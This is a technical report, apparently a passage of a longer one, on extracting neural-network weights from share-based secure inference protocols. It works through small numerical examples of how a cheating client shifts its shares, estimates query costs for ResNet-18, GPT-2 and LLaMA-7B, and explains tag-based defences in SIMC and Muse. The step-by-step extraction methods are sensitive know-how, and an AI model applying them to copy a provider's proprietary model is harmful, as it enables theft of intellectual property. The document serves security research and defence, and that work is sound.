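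In the small network, the client can start with the last layer, because it sees that layer's output. It sends the input (0, 0), makes both hidden values 0, and adds 1 to the first one after the ReLU. The last layer receives (1, 0) and returns 2, which is its first weight. If the client adds 1 to the second hidden value instead, the layer returns 5, which is its second weight.

Next comes the first layer. With the input (1, 0), the hidden values are 3 and −2, which are the two weights attached to the first input. An honest client can't see the −2, because ReLU replaces it with zero. A dishonest client lets one hidden value through at a time. It raises the first by 20, lowers the second by 20, and takes the 20 off the first again after the ReLU. With the same masks as before, (40, 60) and (17, 80), the shares are:

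| Point in the run | Client's correct share | Share the client uses | Hidden value that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first linear layer | (60, 35) | (80, 15) | (23, −22) |
| After ReLU | (6, 17) | (83, 17) | (3, 0) |
| After the last linear layer | 53 | 53 | 6 |

The score is 6. The client already knows that the last layer multiplied the first hidden value by 2, so the weight is 3. It then swaps the two shifts to let the second value through, and gets −10. Dividing by 5, the last layer's other weight, gives −2. An honest client could never get a negative score from this network, because both weights in the last layer are positive and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. But the server can't notice the negative score, because only the client sees it.

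Two more queries with the input (0, 1) complete the set:

| Query | What the client does | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overwrites the hidden values with (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Overwrites the hidden values with (0, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Sends (1, 0) and lets the first hidden value through | 6 | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |
| 4 | Sends (1, 0) and lets the second through | −10 | −10 ÷ 5 = −2 |
| 5 | Sends (0, 1) and lets the first through | −2 | −2 ÷ 2 = −1 |
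| 6 | Sends (0, 1) and lets the second through | 5 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

The client has all six weights after six queries. It can choose every shift before the query begins, so the attack also works on Delphi, where the client must fix its shifts during preprocessing.

### Deeper networks and more scores

A client can work backwards through a deeper network in the same way. To recover a middle layer, it overwrites the outputs of the ReLUs just before that layer with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and cancels every ReLU after the layer. The earlier layers then have no effect on the score, and the later layers combine into one matrix, which the client knows because it has already recovered those layers. If the layers also add constants, the client overwrites the inputs with zeros, measures what the constants contribute, and subtracts that from its other measurements.

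More scores mean fewer queries. Suppose the small network had a second score, with the weights (1, 3) in its last layer. With the input (1, 0), the client could let both hidden values through at once and get the scores −4 and −3. If the hidden values are a and b, this gives two equations:

- 2a + 5b = −4
- a + 3b = −3

Their solution is a = 3 and b = −2, so one query does the work of queries 3 and 4.

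If a layer has m inputs and k outputs, and the client receives n scores per query, each query gives n equations for the k weights attached to one input. When k is larger than n, the client lets only n hidden values through at a time, so it needs k/n queries per input and mk/n for the layer, provided that the equations are independent. The total is the number of weights divided by the number of scores. Chen and Fan give the same figure for the Muse attack. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters and 1,000 classes, it comes to about 12,000 queries.

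Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared their attack with the best earlier one for clients that follow the rules, by Carlini and colleagues. They report that theirs needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries in the paper's abstract, and 24 to 312 times fewer in their slides. The range in the slides is what one query per weight would give on the networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted, each of which has a single score:

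| Neurons per layer, from input to output | Weights | Queries by Carlini and colleagues | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 30 |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 65,500 | 312 |

(Carlini and colleagues list 420 weights for the network with two layers of 20, but its layer sizes give 620.) The advantage of cheating is largest on small networks with several layers, where a client that follows the rules spends most of its queries searching for the points at which ReLUs switch, a search that a cheating client can skip.

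The slides also report tests on networks "100x deeper and with 60x the parameters". If the comparison is with the largest network in the table, that means about 6 million parameters. The depth is less clear. Carlini and colleagues' deepest network has three hidden layers, so a hundredfold increase would mean hundreds of layers, but Chen and Fan list 10 as the greatest depth for Muse. The slides deserve more trust because they are the first-hand account. Depth should matter little to this attack, because the number of queries depends on the total number of weights, regardless of how many layers there are.

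The trick also works on functions other than ReLU. SecMoE's formula for GeLU returns zero below −5 and leaves its input unchanged above 3, so a client can use the same two shifts to set a value to zero or pass it through. Chen and Fan say that their attack, which uses similar shifts, works in essentially the same way on other piecewise-linear functions. If a function is linear over only part of its range, the client can shift the hidden values into that part.

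### Finding a tie between two labels

If the server returns only labels, the client has no score to divide. But the parties also compute the label from shares, so the client can shift the scores just before the comparison.

Chen and Fan use this to find a critical point, their term for an input and a set of shifts for which the two highest scores are equal. The client tries random shifts until two of them give different labels. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them to find where the label changes.

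Suppose the small network again answers "high" for scores above 10 and "low" otherwise. The client sends (1, 0), whose true score is 6. The answer is "low" without a shift and "high" when the client adds 16 to the score. The client then tries adding 8 and gets "high", then 4 and gets "low", then 6 and 5, which both give "high". The label therefore changes between 4 and 5, and adding 4 puts the score exactly at the threshold.

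This search recovers something close to the score, since the client now knows that the score was 4 below the threshold. In a network with many classes, the same search gives the difference between two scores. A client could therefore reconstruct score differences from labels and continue with the Muse attack, though each difference would require its own search. Chen and Fan chose a method that depends less on what the later layers do to the numbers.

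### Measuring a hidden value with yes-or-no answers

At a critical point, the slightest change in the scores breaks the tie, so the client can check whether a pair of shifts has cancelled out. Chen and Fan borrowed the idea from safe-error attacks on hardware, in which an attacker disturbs a chip at a chosen moment and sees whether the output changes.

The check takes two queries. The client adds a tiny amount to the score of one tied class, which should make that class the answer, then does the same for the other class in the second query. If both queries return the expected label, the scores are still tied. If the scores are no longer equal, one of the two labels will almost certainly be wrong.

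In the small network, the input (2, 1) gives a score of exactly 10, so it is already a critical point. The answer is "low", but it becomes "high" if the client adds 1 to the score. No other score meets both conditions.

Now suppose the client wants the first hidden value, which is 5. It subtracts h before the ReLU and adds h afterwards, so the next layer receives

ReLU(5 − h) + h.

For h = 4 the next layer receives 1 + 4 = 5, and for h = 5 it receives 0 + 5 = 5. In both cases the score stays at 10 and the tie holds. For h = 6 the ReLU returns 0 again, but the client adds 6, so the next layer receives 6 and the score rises to 12. The answer is now "high" even without the extra 1. The tie breaks only when h exceeds 5, so the hidden value is 5.

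The second hidden value is −3, and this method doesn't work on negative values. The ReLU turns −3 into zero, so adding h afterwards would break the tie at once. The client instead adds h before the ReLU and leaves the output alone. For h = 3 the ReLU still returns zero, but for h = 4 it returns 1 and the score rises to 15. The hidden value is therefore −3.

To find out which method to use, the client first lowers the hidden value by 1 and leaves the output alone. This breaks the tie if the value is positive and changes nothing if it is negative or zero.

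Either way, the client searches for the largest h that leaves the tie intact, again by testing midpoints. Because the client sees labels instead of scores, each test gives only a yes or no, so the search takes roughly one test per binary digit of precision.

### From hidden values to weights

A client that can measure every hidden value entering and leaving a linear layer has a set of equations for that layer's weights, and more inputs give it more equations. Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026), in *CRISP*, tested only the last step of such an attack, solving for the weights, on a fully connected layer of a seven-layer network. They assumed that a protocol flaw had already exposed the layer's inputs and outputs, and used linear regression to recover the weights. The mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, which allows a typical error of up to 0.01 per weight. That is a large error if the weights themselves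 are small.

Chen and Fan's client avoids solving large systems of equations. It first overwrites the layer's inputs with zeros and measures the outputs, each of which now equals its constant. It then changes one input to a known number x. An output with weight w for that input and constant b is now wx + b, so the client measures it, subtracts b and divides by x to find w. In the small network, where the constants are zero, the input (10, 0) would give hidden values of 30 and −20, and dividing by 10 gives the weights 3 and −2.

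A convolution reuses its weights across the image, so the client can measure one weight in many places at once. Suppose the layer slides three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, along a row of numbers, and the client sets the row to 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The first window contains (0, 1, 0) and gives w₂, the second contains (1, 0, 0) and gives w₁, the third contains (0, 0, 1) and gives w₃, and then the pattern repeats. Every third output has the same value, so the client can shift all of these outputs together. If the shift is slightly too large, they all change at the same time, and the tie is more likely to break. For an image, the client sets one pixel in every three-by-three block.

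The client also uses larger inputs for larger layers, presumably because those layers tend to have smaller weights. Chen and Fan's formula gives inputs of 12 instead of 1 for a layer with 64 input channels and three-by-three windows.

If a max-pooling step comes before the ReLU, the ReLU receives only the largest value in each window. Suppose the client is targeting the 5 in a window that contains 5, 2, −3 and 7. The ReLU would receive the 7, so subtracting from the 5 would have no effect. The client therefore subtracts a large number from every other value in the window, which makes the 5 the maximum. Windows often overlap, so the 5 may now be the maximum in several of them. When the client subtracts h from the 5, it has to add h to every affected output.

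No ReLU follows the last linear layer, so the client can't use the cancelling shifts there and can only search for ties between scores. If it sets all of the layer's inputs to zero and finds that class A ties with class B after adding 0.3 to B's score, then A's constant is 0.3 larger than B's. Repeating this with one input switched on gives the differences between the classes' weights for that input.

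The client learns only the differences between the classes' weights for each input, not the weights themselves. If the server added 5 to every class's weight for the same input, all the scores would change by the same amount and the label would stay the same, so no method based on labels could detect the change. In ResNet-18, the last layer has 512 inputs and 1,000 classes. One number remains unknown for each input and one more for the constants, for a total of 513 in the whole network, none of which affects a label.

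### The ResNet-18 experiment

Chen and Fan's attack on a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, or about 536 million queries for all 11.7 million parameters. A test takes up to two queries, so each parameter needed an average of about 23 tests or slightly more.

The recovered weights had an average relative error of 4.35 × 10⁻⁵, and the recovered constants had an average relative error of 6.68 × 10⁻⁶. At that average, a weight of 0.75 would be off by about 0.00003.

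When a skip connection in ResNet-18 adds earlier values to a layer's output, the client sets those values to zero so that only the layer it is measuring contributes to the sum. Some skip connections also have their own convolution weights, which the client can measure in the same way.

Errors in the recovered weights were larger in layers closer to the output, except the last. Chen and Fan explain that in these layers, a change in a hidden value occasionally raises or lowers both tied scores by nearly the same amount. The scores then stay tied after a shift that should have separated them, and the client overestimates the hidden value. Repeating the measurement from a different critical point reduces the problem.

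The client can measure each layer without knowing the others. An error in one layer therefore doesn't spread to the next, and several clients could divide the layers among themselves. In the attack by Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, the client has to recover the first layer before starting on the second.

The three attacks differ in what the client has to see and do:

| Attack | Output the client sees | Does the client break the rules? | Queries per weight | What it recovers |
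|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Scores | No | 24 to 312 | An equivalent network |
| Lehmkuhl and colleagues | Scores | Yes | One divided by the number of scores | The exact weights |
| Chen and Fan | Labels | Yes | 45.8 | The weights, apart from some constants in the last layer |

Withholding the scores still helps the server, raising the number of queries needed for ResNet-18 from about 12,000 to 536 million. But it is a much weaker defence against a client that cheats than against one that follows the rules. The label-only attack by Ito, Miura and Todo, in which the client follows the rules, needed 5.3 billion queries for a network with only 64 hidden neurons, about ten times as many as Chen and Fan needed for ResNet-18.

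### What changes in a real protocol

Neither attack seems to have been run against a working protocol. Chen and Fan describe only an implementation in PyTorch, an ordinary machine-learning library, so they presumably added the shifts directly to the hidden values. Lehmkuhl and colleagues published their attack as Python scripts, separate from the Rust code for the protocols, which suggests that they did the same.

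A simulated shift has the same effect on a hidden value as a real one. However, an ordinary PyTorch run leaves out fixed-point arithmetic, which could either help or hinder the client.

The client can round away small errors because the server stores its weights as whole numbers. With eight binary digits after the point, a weight of 0.75 is stored as 192, and the next possible value is 193. If the client overwrites a hidden value with 16, the score should be 12, which is stored as 3,072. Suppose rounding during the computation changes this to 3,073. The client divides by 16 to get 192.06, then rounds to 192, the exact weight. At this precision, rounding would also remove the average error in the ResNet-18 experiment. With 18 binary digits, as in SecMoE, the same error would leave a weight of 0.75 off by about nine in the stored form.

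Fixed-point arithmetic hinders the client when rounding removes a small change before it reaches the output. Suppose the client's h is one step too large, so a hidden value rises by 1/256. If the next weight is 0.25, the effect is only a quarter of a step, and rounding may remove it, in which case the tie holds when it should have broken. In a deep network, the change has to survive many such roundings. To compensate, the client can use larger inputs or shift many equal values together, as it already does for convolutions. The published error rates therefore don't carry over directly to a fixed-point system, but rounding would not stop the attack altogether.

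Fixed-point numbers also help attackers, because values that grow too large wrap around. In the small network, the input (16, 0) makes the first hidden value 48. The input (17, 0) should make it 51, but this wraps around to −46, which ReLU turns into zero. Only a whole-number weight of 3 keeps the value in range for 16 and pushes it out of range for 17. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, use such jumps to extract networks with smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bends for an attacker to find. They report that this recovers all the parameters and needs much less numerical precision than an earlier attack on smooth functions. A cheating client could presumably cause the same jumps anywhere in a network by shifting hidden values to the edge of the range.

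### Why the client gets exact weights

A client that follows the rules can only recover a network that behaves like the original. In the small network, doubling the first neuron's weights from (3, −1) to (6, −2) and halving its weight in the last layer from 2 to 1 leaves every score unchanged:

1 × ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂) = 2 × ReLU(3x₁ − x₂).

Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights in the last layer, doesn't change the scores either. Ordinary queries can't distinguish these networks, however many the client makes, so Carlini and colleagues judge a copy by how closely its outputs match the original's. They call a copy (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if its output is within ε of the original's on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

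Shifts remove this ambiguity. If the client adds 1 to the first hidden value after the ReLU, the score rises by 2 in the original network but only by 1 in the rescaled one. The client can distinguish the two networks because it knows the size of the shift in the server's own units. It also learns the order of the neurons, because it chooses which position to shift.

An equivalent network is as useful as the exact weights to someone who only wants a working copy. The shifts help more by reducing the number of queries the client needs and by letting it reach layers that ordinary queries can't easily isolate.

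### Why shuffling barely helps

The server could defend against this attack by shuffling the hidden values before each ReLU and restoring their order afterwards, so that the client doesn't know which value it is shifting. Chen and Fan say this would make their attack harder only by a constant factor, but they don't give a calculation.

Shuffling would do little against a client that receives several scores. The client can cancel or silence all the ReLUs in a layer by using the same shift for every hidden value, so the order makes no difference there. The order matters only when the client adds 1 to a single value after the ReLU, because the 1 now lands on a random neuron. But each neuron has its own weights in the last layer and so leaves its own pattern in the scores, which lets the client recognise a neuron it has hit before. Hitting all 512 neurons in a layer at least once would take about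 3,500 queries on average instead of 512. The client would then have all the weights but not the original order of the neurons, which doesn't affect the predictions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, defeated shuffling in a different setting, where the client follows the rules. They studied faster protocols that let the client see the hidden values and compute the non-linear layers itself. The server shuffles these values differently for each query, which earlier researchers considered safe because even 100 values have about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

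The client doesn't have to guess the order if it can produce two lists of hidden values that are almost the same. If it sees (5, −3) after one query and (−2.9999, 5.0001) after another, the 5 belongs with the 5.0001. For longer lists, a standard matching algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total squared difference.

A language model takes words or parts of words as input, so the client can't change its input by a tiny amount. Li and colleagues instead sent the same prompt repeatedly. Many secure-inference protocols make small random errors when they rescale fixed-point numbers, and these errors changed the hidden values by the small amounts the attack needed. Once the lists of hidden values were in a common order, the client could solve for the weights of each linear layer, up to the order of its rows and columns.

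Li and colleagues tested this on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, using about 33,000 and 49,000 queries respectively. The matching put fewer than 2% of the values in the wrong place. Solving for the weights was harder, because nearly identical lists give nearly identical equations, which magnify numerical errors. The copy of GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy's perplexity fell to 21.15. The researchers expect copies of larger models to be less accurate.

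A cheating client could change the hidden values by any amount, so it wouldn't have to wait for rounding errors. Li and colleagues excluded this from their own attack because it would break the protocol's rules and make the problem trivial.

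## How practical are these attacks against today's models?

Each query in these attacks requires a complete secure inference, so how practical the attacks are depends on how long one inference takes. According to *Gecko*, optimised private-inference systems still need about one minute to classify an image with ResNet-50. At that speed, the roughly 11,700 queries that a cheating client needs to extract ResNet-18 from its scores would take eight days. The 536 million queries of Chen and Fan's label-only attack would take about 1,020 years.

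One minute is only a rough guide, partly because some private-inference systems keep everything encrypted and give the client no shares to alter. Cheetah does use shares, and it took just under 2.5 minutes to run ResNet-50 over a long-distance connection. At that speed, the attack would take about 20 days with scores and 2,500 years with labels. Cheetah transfers 2.3 gigabytes per image, so the attack would need 27 terabytes of traffic with scores and 1.2 billion gigabytes with labels. These figures are probably all too high, because ResNet-18 has about half as many parameters as ResNet-50.

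Small networks are much easier to steal. A digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 output scores has about 102,000 weights. If each query took 0.03 seconds, as in Gazelle's digit test, a cheating client that received the scores could extract the weights in about five minutes. If it received only labels and needed 45.8 queries per parameter, as for ResNet-18, extraction would take about 39 hours. Making secure inference faster for honest clients also speeds up the attack.

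An attacker can also open many accounts and query from them in parallel. With 100 accounts and one minute per query, extracting ResNet-18 would take two hours if the attacker sees scores and ten years if it sees only labels. With 10,000 accounts, the label-only attack would take 37 days. But the attacker has to do the client's share of the work for every query, which can require a powerful machine. Shen and colleagues gave each party 64 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory in their tests. The server would also have to run 10,000 inferences at once, which its owner would surely notice.

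### Query limits and partial theft

A hospital that sends 100 images a day makes 11,700 queries in about four months, so a limit that allows this much use would not stop the attack that uses scores. The same hospital would need 14,700 years to make 536 million queries. Query limits are therefore a good defence only if the server returns labels rather than scores and the model is large.

A query limit also has to apply to each person or organisation, since an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) recommend verifying who has access, limiting the rate of queries and auditing the outputs. The server in a two-party protocol can do the first two, but it can't audit outputs that only the client sees.

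An attacker may not need the whole model. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so it has 513,000 parameters, including biases. A cheating client that receives scores can recover them with 513 queries, one for each input and one for the biases. At one minute per query, this takes less than nine hours.

The last layer can be the most valuable part, because companies often take a public network and train only its last layer for their own task. In that case, the client can steal the layer without cheating: it can run the public layers on its own computer, send about 513 ordinary images to the server and solve for the last layer's weights. Cheating helps when the company has also changed the earlier layers, because the client then can't calculate the last layer's inputs. The stolen layer is less useful by itself in this case, though an attacker could attach it to the public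 version of the other layers and train the combined network further.

With labels, the client can pick any single layer. ResNet-18's first layer has only 9,408 weights. At the average rate, the client would need about 431,000 queries, which would take about ten months at one minute per query.

### How fast is secure inference for language models?

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These embeddings then pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

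In *PrivTF*, Peng, Xue and colleagues explain why protocols for image networks don't easily extend to transformers. Looking up an embedding is trivial without encryption, but a server that must not learn the token may have to process a table with tens of thousands of entries. Transformers also use softmax, GeLU and normalisation, which are harder to compute on shares than ReLU.

BOLT (2024) and BumbleBee (2025), two of the main two-party systems, both assume semi-honest parties. BumbleBee took about eight minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost three days.

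Ma and colleagues ran both systems on their own hardware to compare them with FuseFSS. The table combines their results with those from Shen and colleagues and from the LLaMA-7B test in the BumbleBee paper.

| System | Model and input | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | BERT, 128 tokens | 295 to 354 seconds | 58 GB sent |
| BumbleBee | BERT, 128 tokens | 290 seconds | Not measured |
| BumbleBee | GPT-2, 128 tokens | 287 seconds | Not measured |
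| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B, one new token | About 8 minutes | Not given |
| BumbleBee | Switch-Base with 128 experts, 8 tokens | 32.3 minutes | 19.1 GB sent |
| SecMoE | Switch-Base with 128 experts, 8 tokens | 12.1 minutes | 2.9 GB sent |
| FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 8.9 seconds | 134 GB of prepared keys |

The BumbleBee times for BERT and GPT-2 may be too high. Ma and colleagues ran BumbleBee without a GPU because the encrypted version failed to compile for one. The same software took 41 seconds on GPT-2 even with a GPU and no encryption, which suggests that part of the time was spent setting up the program.

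Other systems are faster on small models. *Nimbus* (2024) reports running BERT at least 2.7 times as fast as BumbleBee with 60% less communication. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.8 times over BumbleBee with GPUs and 13 times over BOLT.

SecMoE's Switch-Base also has 7 billion parameters, but each token uses only one of the 128 experts in a layer, so it needs much less computation than LLaMA-7B. On a slower network with a 4-millisecond delay, SecMoE took 14.7 minutes. Shen and colleagues say that practical models are still up to 100 times larger than existing systems can handle.

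FuseFSS is much faster because it works in a different setting. The client splits its input between two servers that must not collude, and a trusted dealer prepares the random numbers and keys. The 8.9-second runtime excludes this preparation. Generating the keys took another 5.1 seconds, and sending 134 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 minutes. The servers need new keys for each inference.

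The attack on this report's small network would not work on FuseFSS, because the client takes no part in the calculation between layers. FuseFSS also treats the model's weights as public by default, so in that setting the client has no secret weights to steal.

### Would altered shares work on a transformer?

No one appears to have published an experiment that uses altered shares to extract a transformer's weights. The closest work is Li and colleagues' attack on shuffling, but it targets protocols that reveal the hidden values to the client. BOLT, BumbleBee and SecMoE keep those values in shares.

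The client can still alter its shares in those three systems. In SecMoE, it could choose which expert processes its text by adding a large number to that expert's score before the parties select the highest score.

A dishonest client may also have more control over the input than an honest one. Peng and colleagues report that BumbleBee looks up embeddings by multiplication under encryption. To look up the third token in the table, an honest client would encrypt a list with a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere. A dishonest client could instead encrypt a list with 0.999 in one place and 0.001 in another, which gives a mixture of two embeddings. It could so change its input by tiny amounts, which Li and colleagues' client could not do.

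Feed-forward layers are probably the easiest to attack, because the shifts that silence or cancel a ReLU also work on SecMoE's version of GeLU. Some models multiply the GeLU result by the output of a second linear layer. In those models, the client can force the GeLU result to zero and then add 1 to it, which leaves only the second layer's output.

**Attention** is harder because it multiplies hidden values by each other. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers called the query, key and value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get an attention score, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of the values.

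If the client sends only one token, softmax is applied to a single score and always returns 1. The output of attention is then the value itself, so the attention layer reduces to two linear layers in a row. This would expose the weights that produce the values, but not those that produce the queries and keys, which no longer affect the output.

To measure the others, the client needs at least two tokens. Suppose it can work out that softmax gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first weight is four times the second, so the attention scores differ by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The client would still have to separate the queries from the keys. If the scores were very unequal, one weight would be too small to measure, but the client could fix this by shifting the scores closer together.

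A normalisation layer subtracts the average of the hidden values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns 5 and −3, which have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, into 1 and −1. The trick that cancels a ReLU fails here because adding 10 to both values also raises the average by 10, which the layer then subtracts.

The client could instead add 1,000 to half of the values and subtract 1,000 from the other half. This pattern would dominate the standard deviation, so the layer would act almost like a weighted sum of the original values, but the layer would also divide them by about 1,000. SecMoE keeps 18 binary digits after the point, so the client could measure a hidden value only to within about 0.004. A larger pattern would lose more precision and could make the numbers wrap around. An attack on a whole transformer would have to overcome these limits, and only an experiment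 can show how well it would work.

Extracting the last layer needs no new method, because no normalisation follows it. In GPT-2, this layer turns 768 hidden values into 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token. The client sends the same text twice and, the second time, adds 1 to one hidden value just before the last layer. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the 50,257 weights applied to that value. Repeating this for all 768 hidden values would take 769 queries, including one unaltered query for comparison. At 287 seconds per query, extracting all of the roughly 39 million weights would take about two and a half days.

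More scores don't always mean fewer queries. All of GPT-2's scores come from the same 768 hidden values, so a query gives at most 768 independent equations, even though it returns 50,257 numbers. If the ResNet attack carried over perfectly, the times would be roughly as follows:

| Weights to extract | Output | Queries | Time at BumbleBee's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | Scores | 769 | 2.5 days |
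| GPT-2, linear layers in all blocks (85 million weights) | Scores | 111,000 | 1 year |
| GPT-2, linear layers in all blocks | Next token only | 3.9 billion | 35,000 years |
| LLaMA-7B, linear layers in all blocks (6.5 billion weights) | Scores | 1.6 million | 24 years |

Only the first row uses a method that should work without changes. The other estimates may be too low because they leave out any extra work caused by normalisation and attention, or too high because they use the time for 128 tokens when many queries would need only one or two. The third row applies to a chat service that returns only text.

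By the same calculation, the queries in Li and colleagues' attack would cost well over a dollar. Their estimate of less than a dollar is based on the prices of an ordinary commercial service, but secure inference takes far more computation. At BumbleBee's speed, their 49,512 queries to GPT-2 would take 164 days. The protocols they attack are tens of times faster than ones that hide everything, so several days is more realistic.

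### Who uses these protocols?

It is unclear whether any company offers share-based two-party inference as a regular service. The research papers report benchmarks but no customers, and some suggest that wide use is unlikely. *Gecko* describes existing private inference as too slow for practical deployment.

Companies that want to keep prompts private can also use secure hardware, which is faster. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) reports that BumbleBee takes eight minutes per token, while PipeLLM, a hardware-based system, reduces throughput by less than 20% on models with 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. The client has to trust the hardware, but for a large language model the gain in speed outweighs that drawback.

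Secure inference is more plausible for small medical or financial models, because the protocols can run them in seconds, but a cheating client could also copy these models fastest.

Chen and Fan, and Li and colleagues, tested their attacks on publicly available models, not on commercial services. If someone attacked a commercial service, the owner might never find out, because the server can't detect altered shares. A lack of reported thefts would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened.

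Researchers still publish protocols that leave this problem open. *Gecko*, from August 2026, explicitly excludes malformed ciphertexts and other departures from the protocol from its threat model. It also excludes clients that encrypt invented features instead of features computed from a real image, which is much like overwriting hidden values. Ma and colleagues call protection against stronger attackers an important next step. Exceptions include *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a three-party system for transformers that is secure against cheating.

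## How can the server detect altered shares, and at what cost?

The server can't check the client's share directly, because it would have to know the hidden value. Muse, SIMC and CRISP instead attach a tag to every hidden value. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret key, and like the value, it is split into shares between the parties. The server draws a new key for each inference and never shows it to the client.

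### How a tag exposes a shift

Suppose the key is 31. In the small network, the first hidden value is 5, so its tag is 31 × 5 = 155, or 58 modulo 97. The client holds 62 as its share of the value and, say, 11 as its share of the tag. The server holds the matching shares, 40 and 47.

If the client adds 20 to its share of the value, the hidden value becomes 25. The correct tag for 25 is 96, so the client would also have to add 38 to its share of the tag, which is 31 × 20 after wrapping. The client knows the 20 but not the key, 31, and it can't learn the key from its shares, which are random. It has to guess what to add to the tag, with 1 chance in 97 of being right. The *SIMC* benchmarks use 44-bit numbers, according to the system's *Artifact Appendix*, so a guess there succeeds about once in 2⁴⁴ attempts, or about 18 trillion.

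Linear layers keep tags correct because tags can be added and multiplied by constants in the same way as the values they belong to. To create the tags, the server runs each linear layer twice under encryption, once with its ordinary weights and once with the weights multiplied by the key. In the small network, where the key is 31, the weights 3 and −1 become 93 and −31. With the input (2, 1), the second run gives 2×93 − 31 = 155, which is the tag of 5. Fang and colleagues estimate that the second run roughly doubles the work for linear layers.

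ReLU doesn't keep tags correct. The hidden −3 has the tag 4, but ReLU changes the value to 0, whose tag is 0, so the ReLU protocol must produce a new tag for its output. In SIMC and CRISP, it also computes a fresh tag for its input from the shares the parties actually enter. If the client is honest, this fresh tag equals the one from the linear layer. If the client enters 82 instead of 62, the fresh tag is 96 and the linear layer's tag is 58, so they differ by 38.

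The parties hold both tags in shares, so they can subtract one tag from the other without exchanging a message. At the end of the inference, the client sends the server its share of the difference. The server adds its own share and releases the last piece of the score only if the total is zero.

The client could also shift a value after the ReLU, so a similar check covers the start of each linear layer. The client encrypts its shares of the value and its tag. The server multiplies the value by the key under encryption and subtracts the tag, which gives zero if the client changed neither share.

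The client has to send only one number for all of these checks. The server gives each difference a random multiplier, which it reveals only after the parties have finished the layers. If the differences were simply added up, a client could shift one value by 20 and another by −20 without being detected, because the resulting differences of 38 and −38 would cancel out. With the multipliers 12 and 70, the total is 12×38 − 70×38 = −2,204, or 27 after wrapping, so the server stops.

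The client learns nothing about the weights from a failed check, because the difference is the key times the shift, whatever the hidden value was. In CRISP's version of the check, the total is a cubic expression in the key. A cubic equation has at most three solutions modulo a prime, so the chance of cheating successfully with a 44-bit prime would be at most a few in 2⁴⁴.

### Muse checks the share before the circuit runs

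Muse builds on Delphi, in which the client fixes all its inputs to the garbled circuits during preprocessing. Lehmkuhl and colleagues therefore put most of their defences into preprocessing.

The client receives tagged results from the linear step. It must attach a zero-knowledge proof to each ciphertext it sends, which prevents the earlier attack that used abnormally large noise.

Next, Muse uses a protocol called conditional disclosure of secrets, instead of oblivious transfer, to give the client its circuit labels. The protocol provides usable labels only if the client's number matches its tag.

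In a simplified version, suppose a label is the number 44 and D is the difference between the expected tag and the actual one. The parties use their shares to compute 44 + 13 × D, where 13 is a random multiplier that the client doesn't know, and only the client learns the result. If the client is honest, D is 0 and it gets 44. If it shifted its share by 20, D is 38 and it gets 538, or 53 after wrapping. The client can't learn anything about the label from 53, because the multiplier could have been any number.

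The real protocol has to do this for every bit of every share, which takes many multiplications on tagged shares. Each multiplication uses up a prepared triple of random numbers a, b and ab. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* that a triple can have valid tags even if its third number is not the product of the other two. Preparing correct triples when the client may cheat takes a lot of work, but Lehmkuhl and colleagues developed a method that does it 8 to 12.5 times faster than earlier ones.

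Once the client has the right labels, the garbled circuit itself prevents cheating, so the online phase needs little extra protection.

The published Muse software is a research prototype. Lehmkuhl and colleagues warn that it doesn't fully implement several components needed for full security, although they say this doesn't affect the benchmarks.

### SIMC computes tags from the circuit's labels

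*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lets the client obtain labels for any share it chooses and leaves the check until the end, which removes the conditional disclosure step. The parties still need a tag for the number the client entered, and SIMC produces it without multiplying hidden numbers.

The garbled circuit adds the two shares and outputs the binary digits of the hidden value and of its ReLU. The client gets one label for each digit, without knowing whether the label stands for 0 or 1. SIMC uses these labels as one-time pads, which are random strings that each hide one message.

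For each digit of the hidden value, the server draws a random number and prepares two messages. The message for 0 is the random number itself, and the message for 1 is the random number plus the key. The server encrypts each message with the matching label, so the client can read only one of them. The hidden value 5 is 101 in binary, and with the key 31 the messages might be:

| Digit | Place value | Message for 0 | Message for 1 | What the client reads |
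|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 51 | 51 |
| 0 | 2 | 60 | 91 | 60 |
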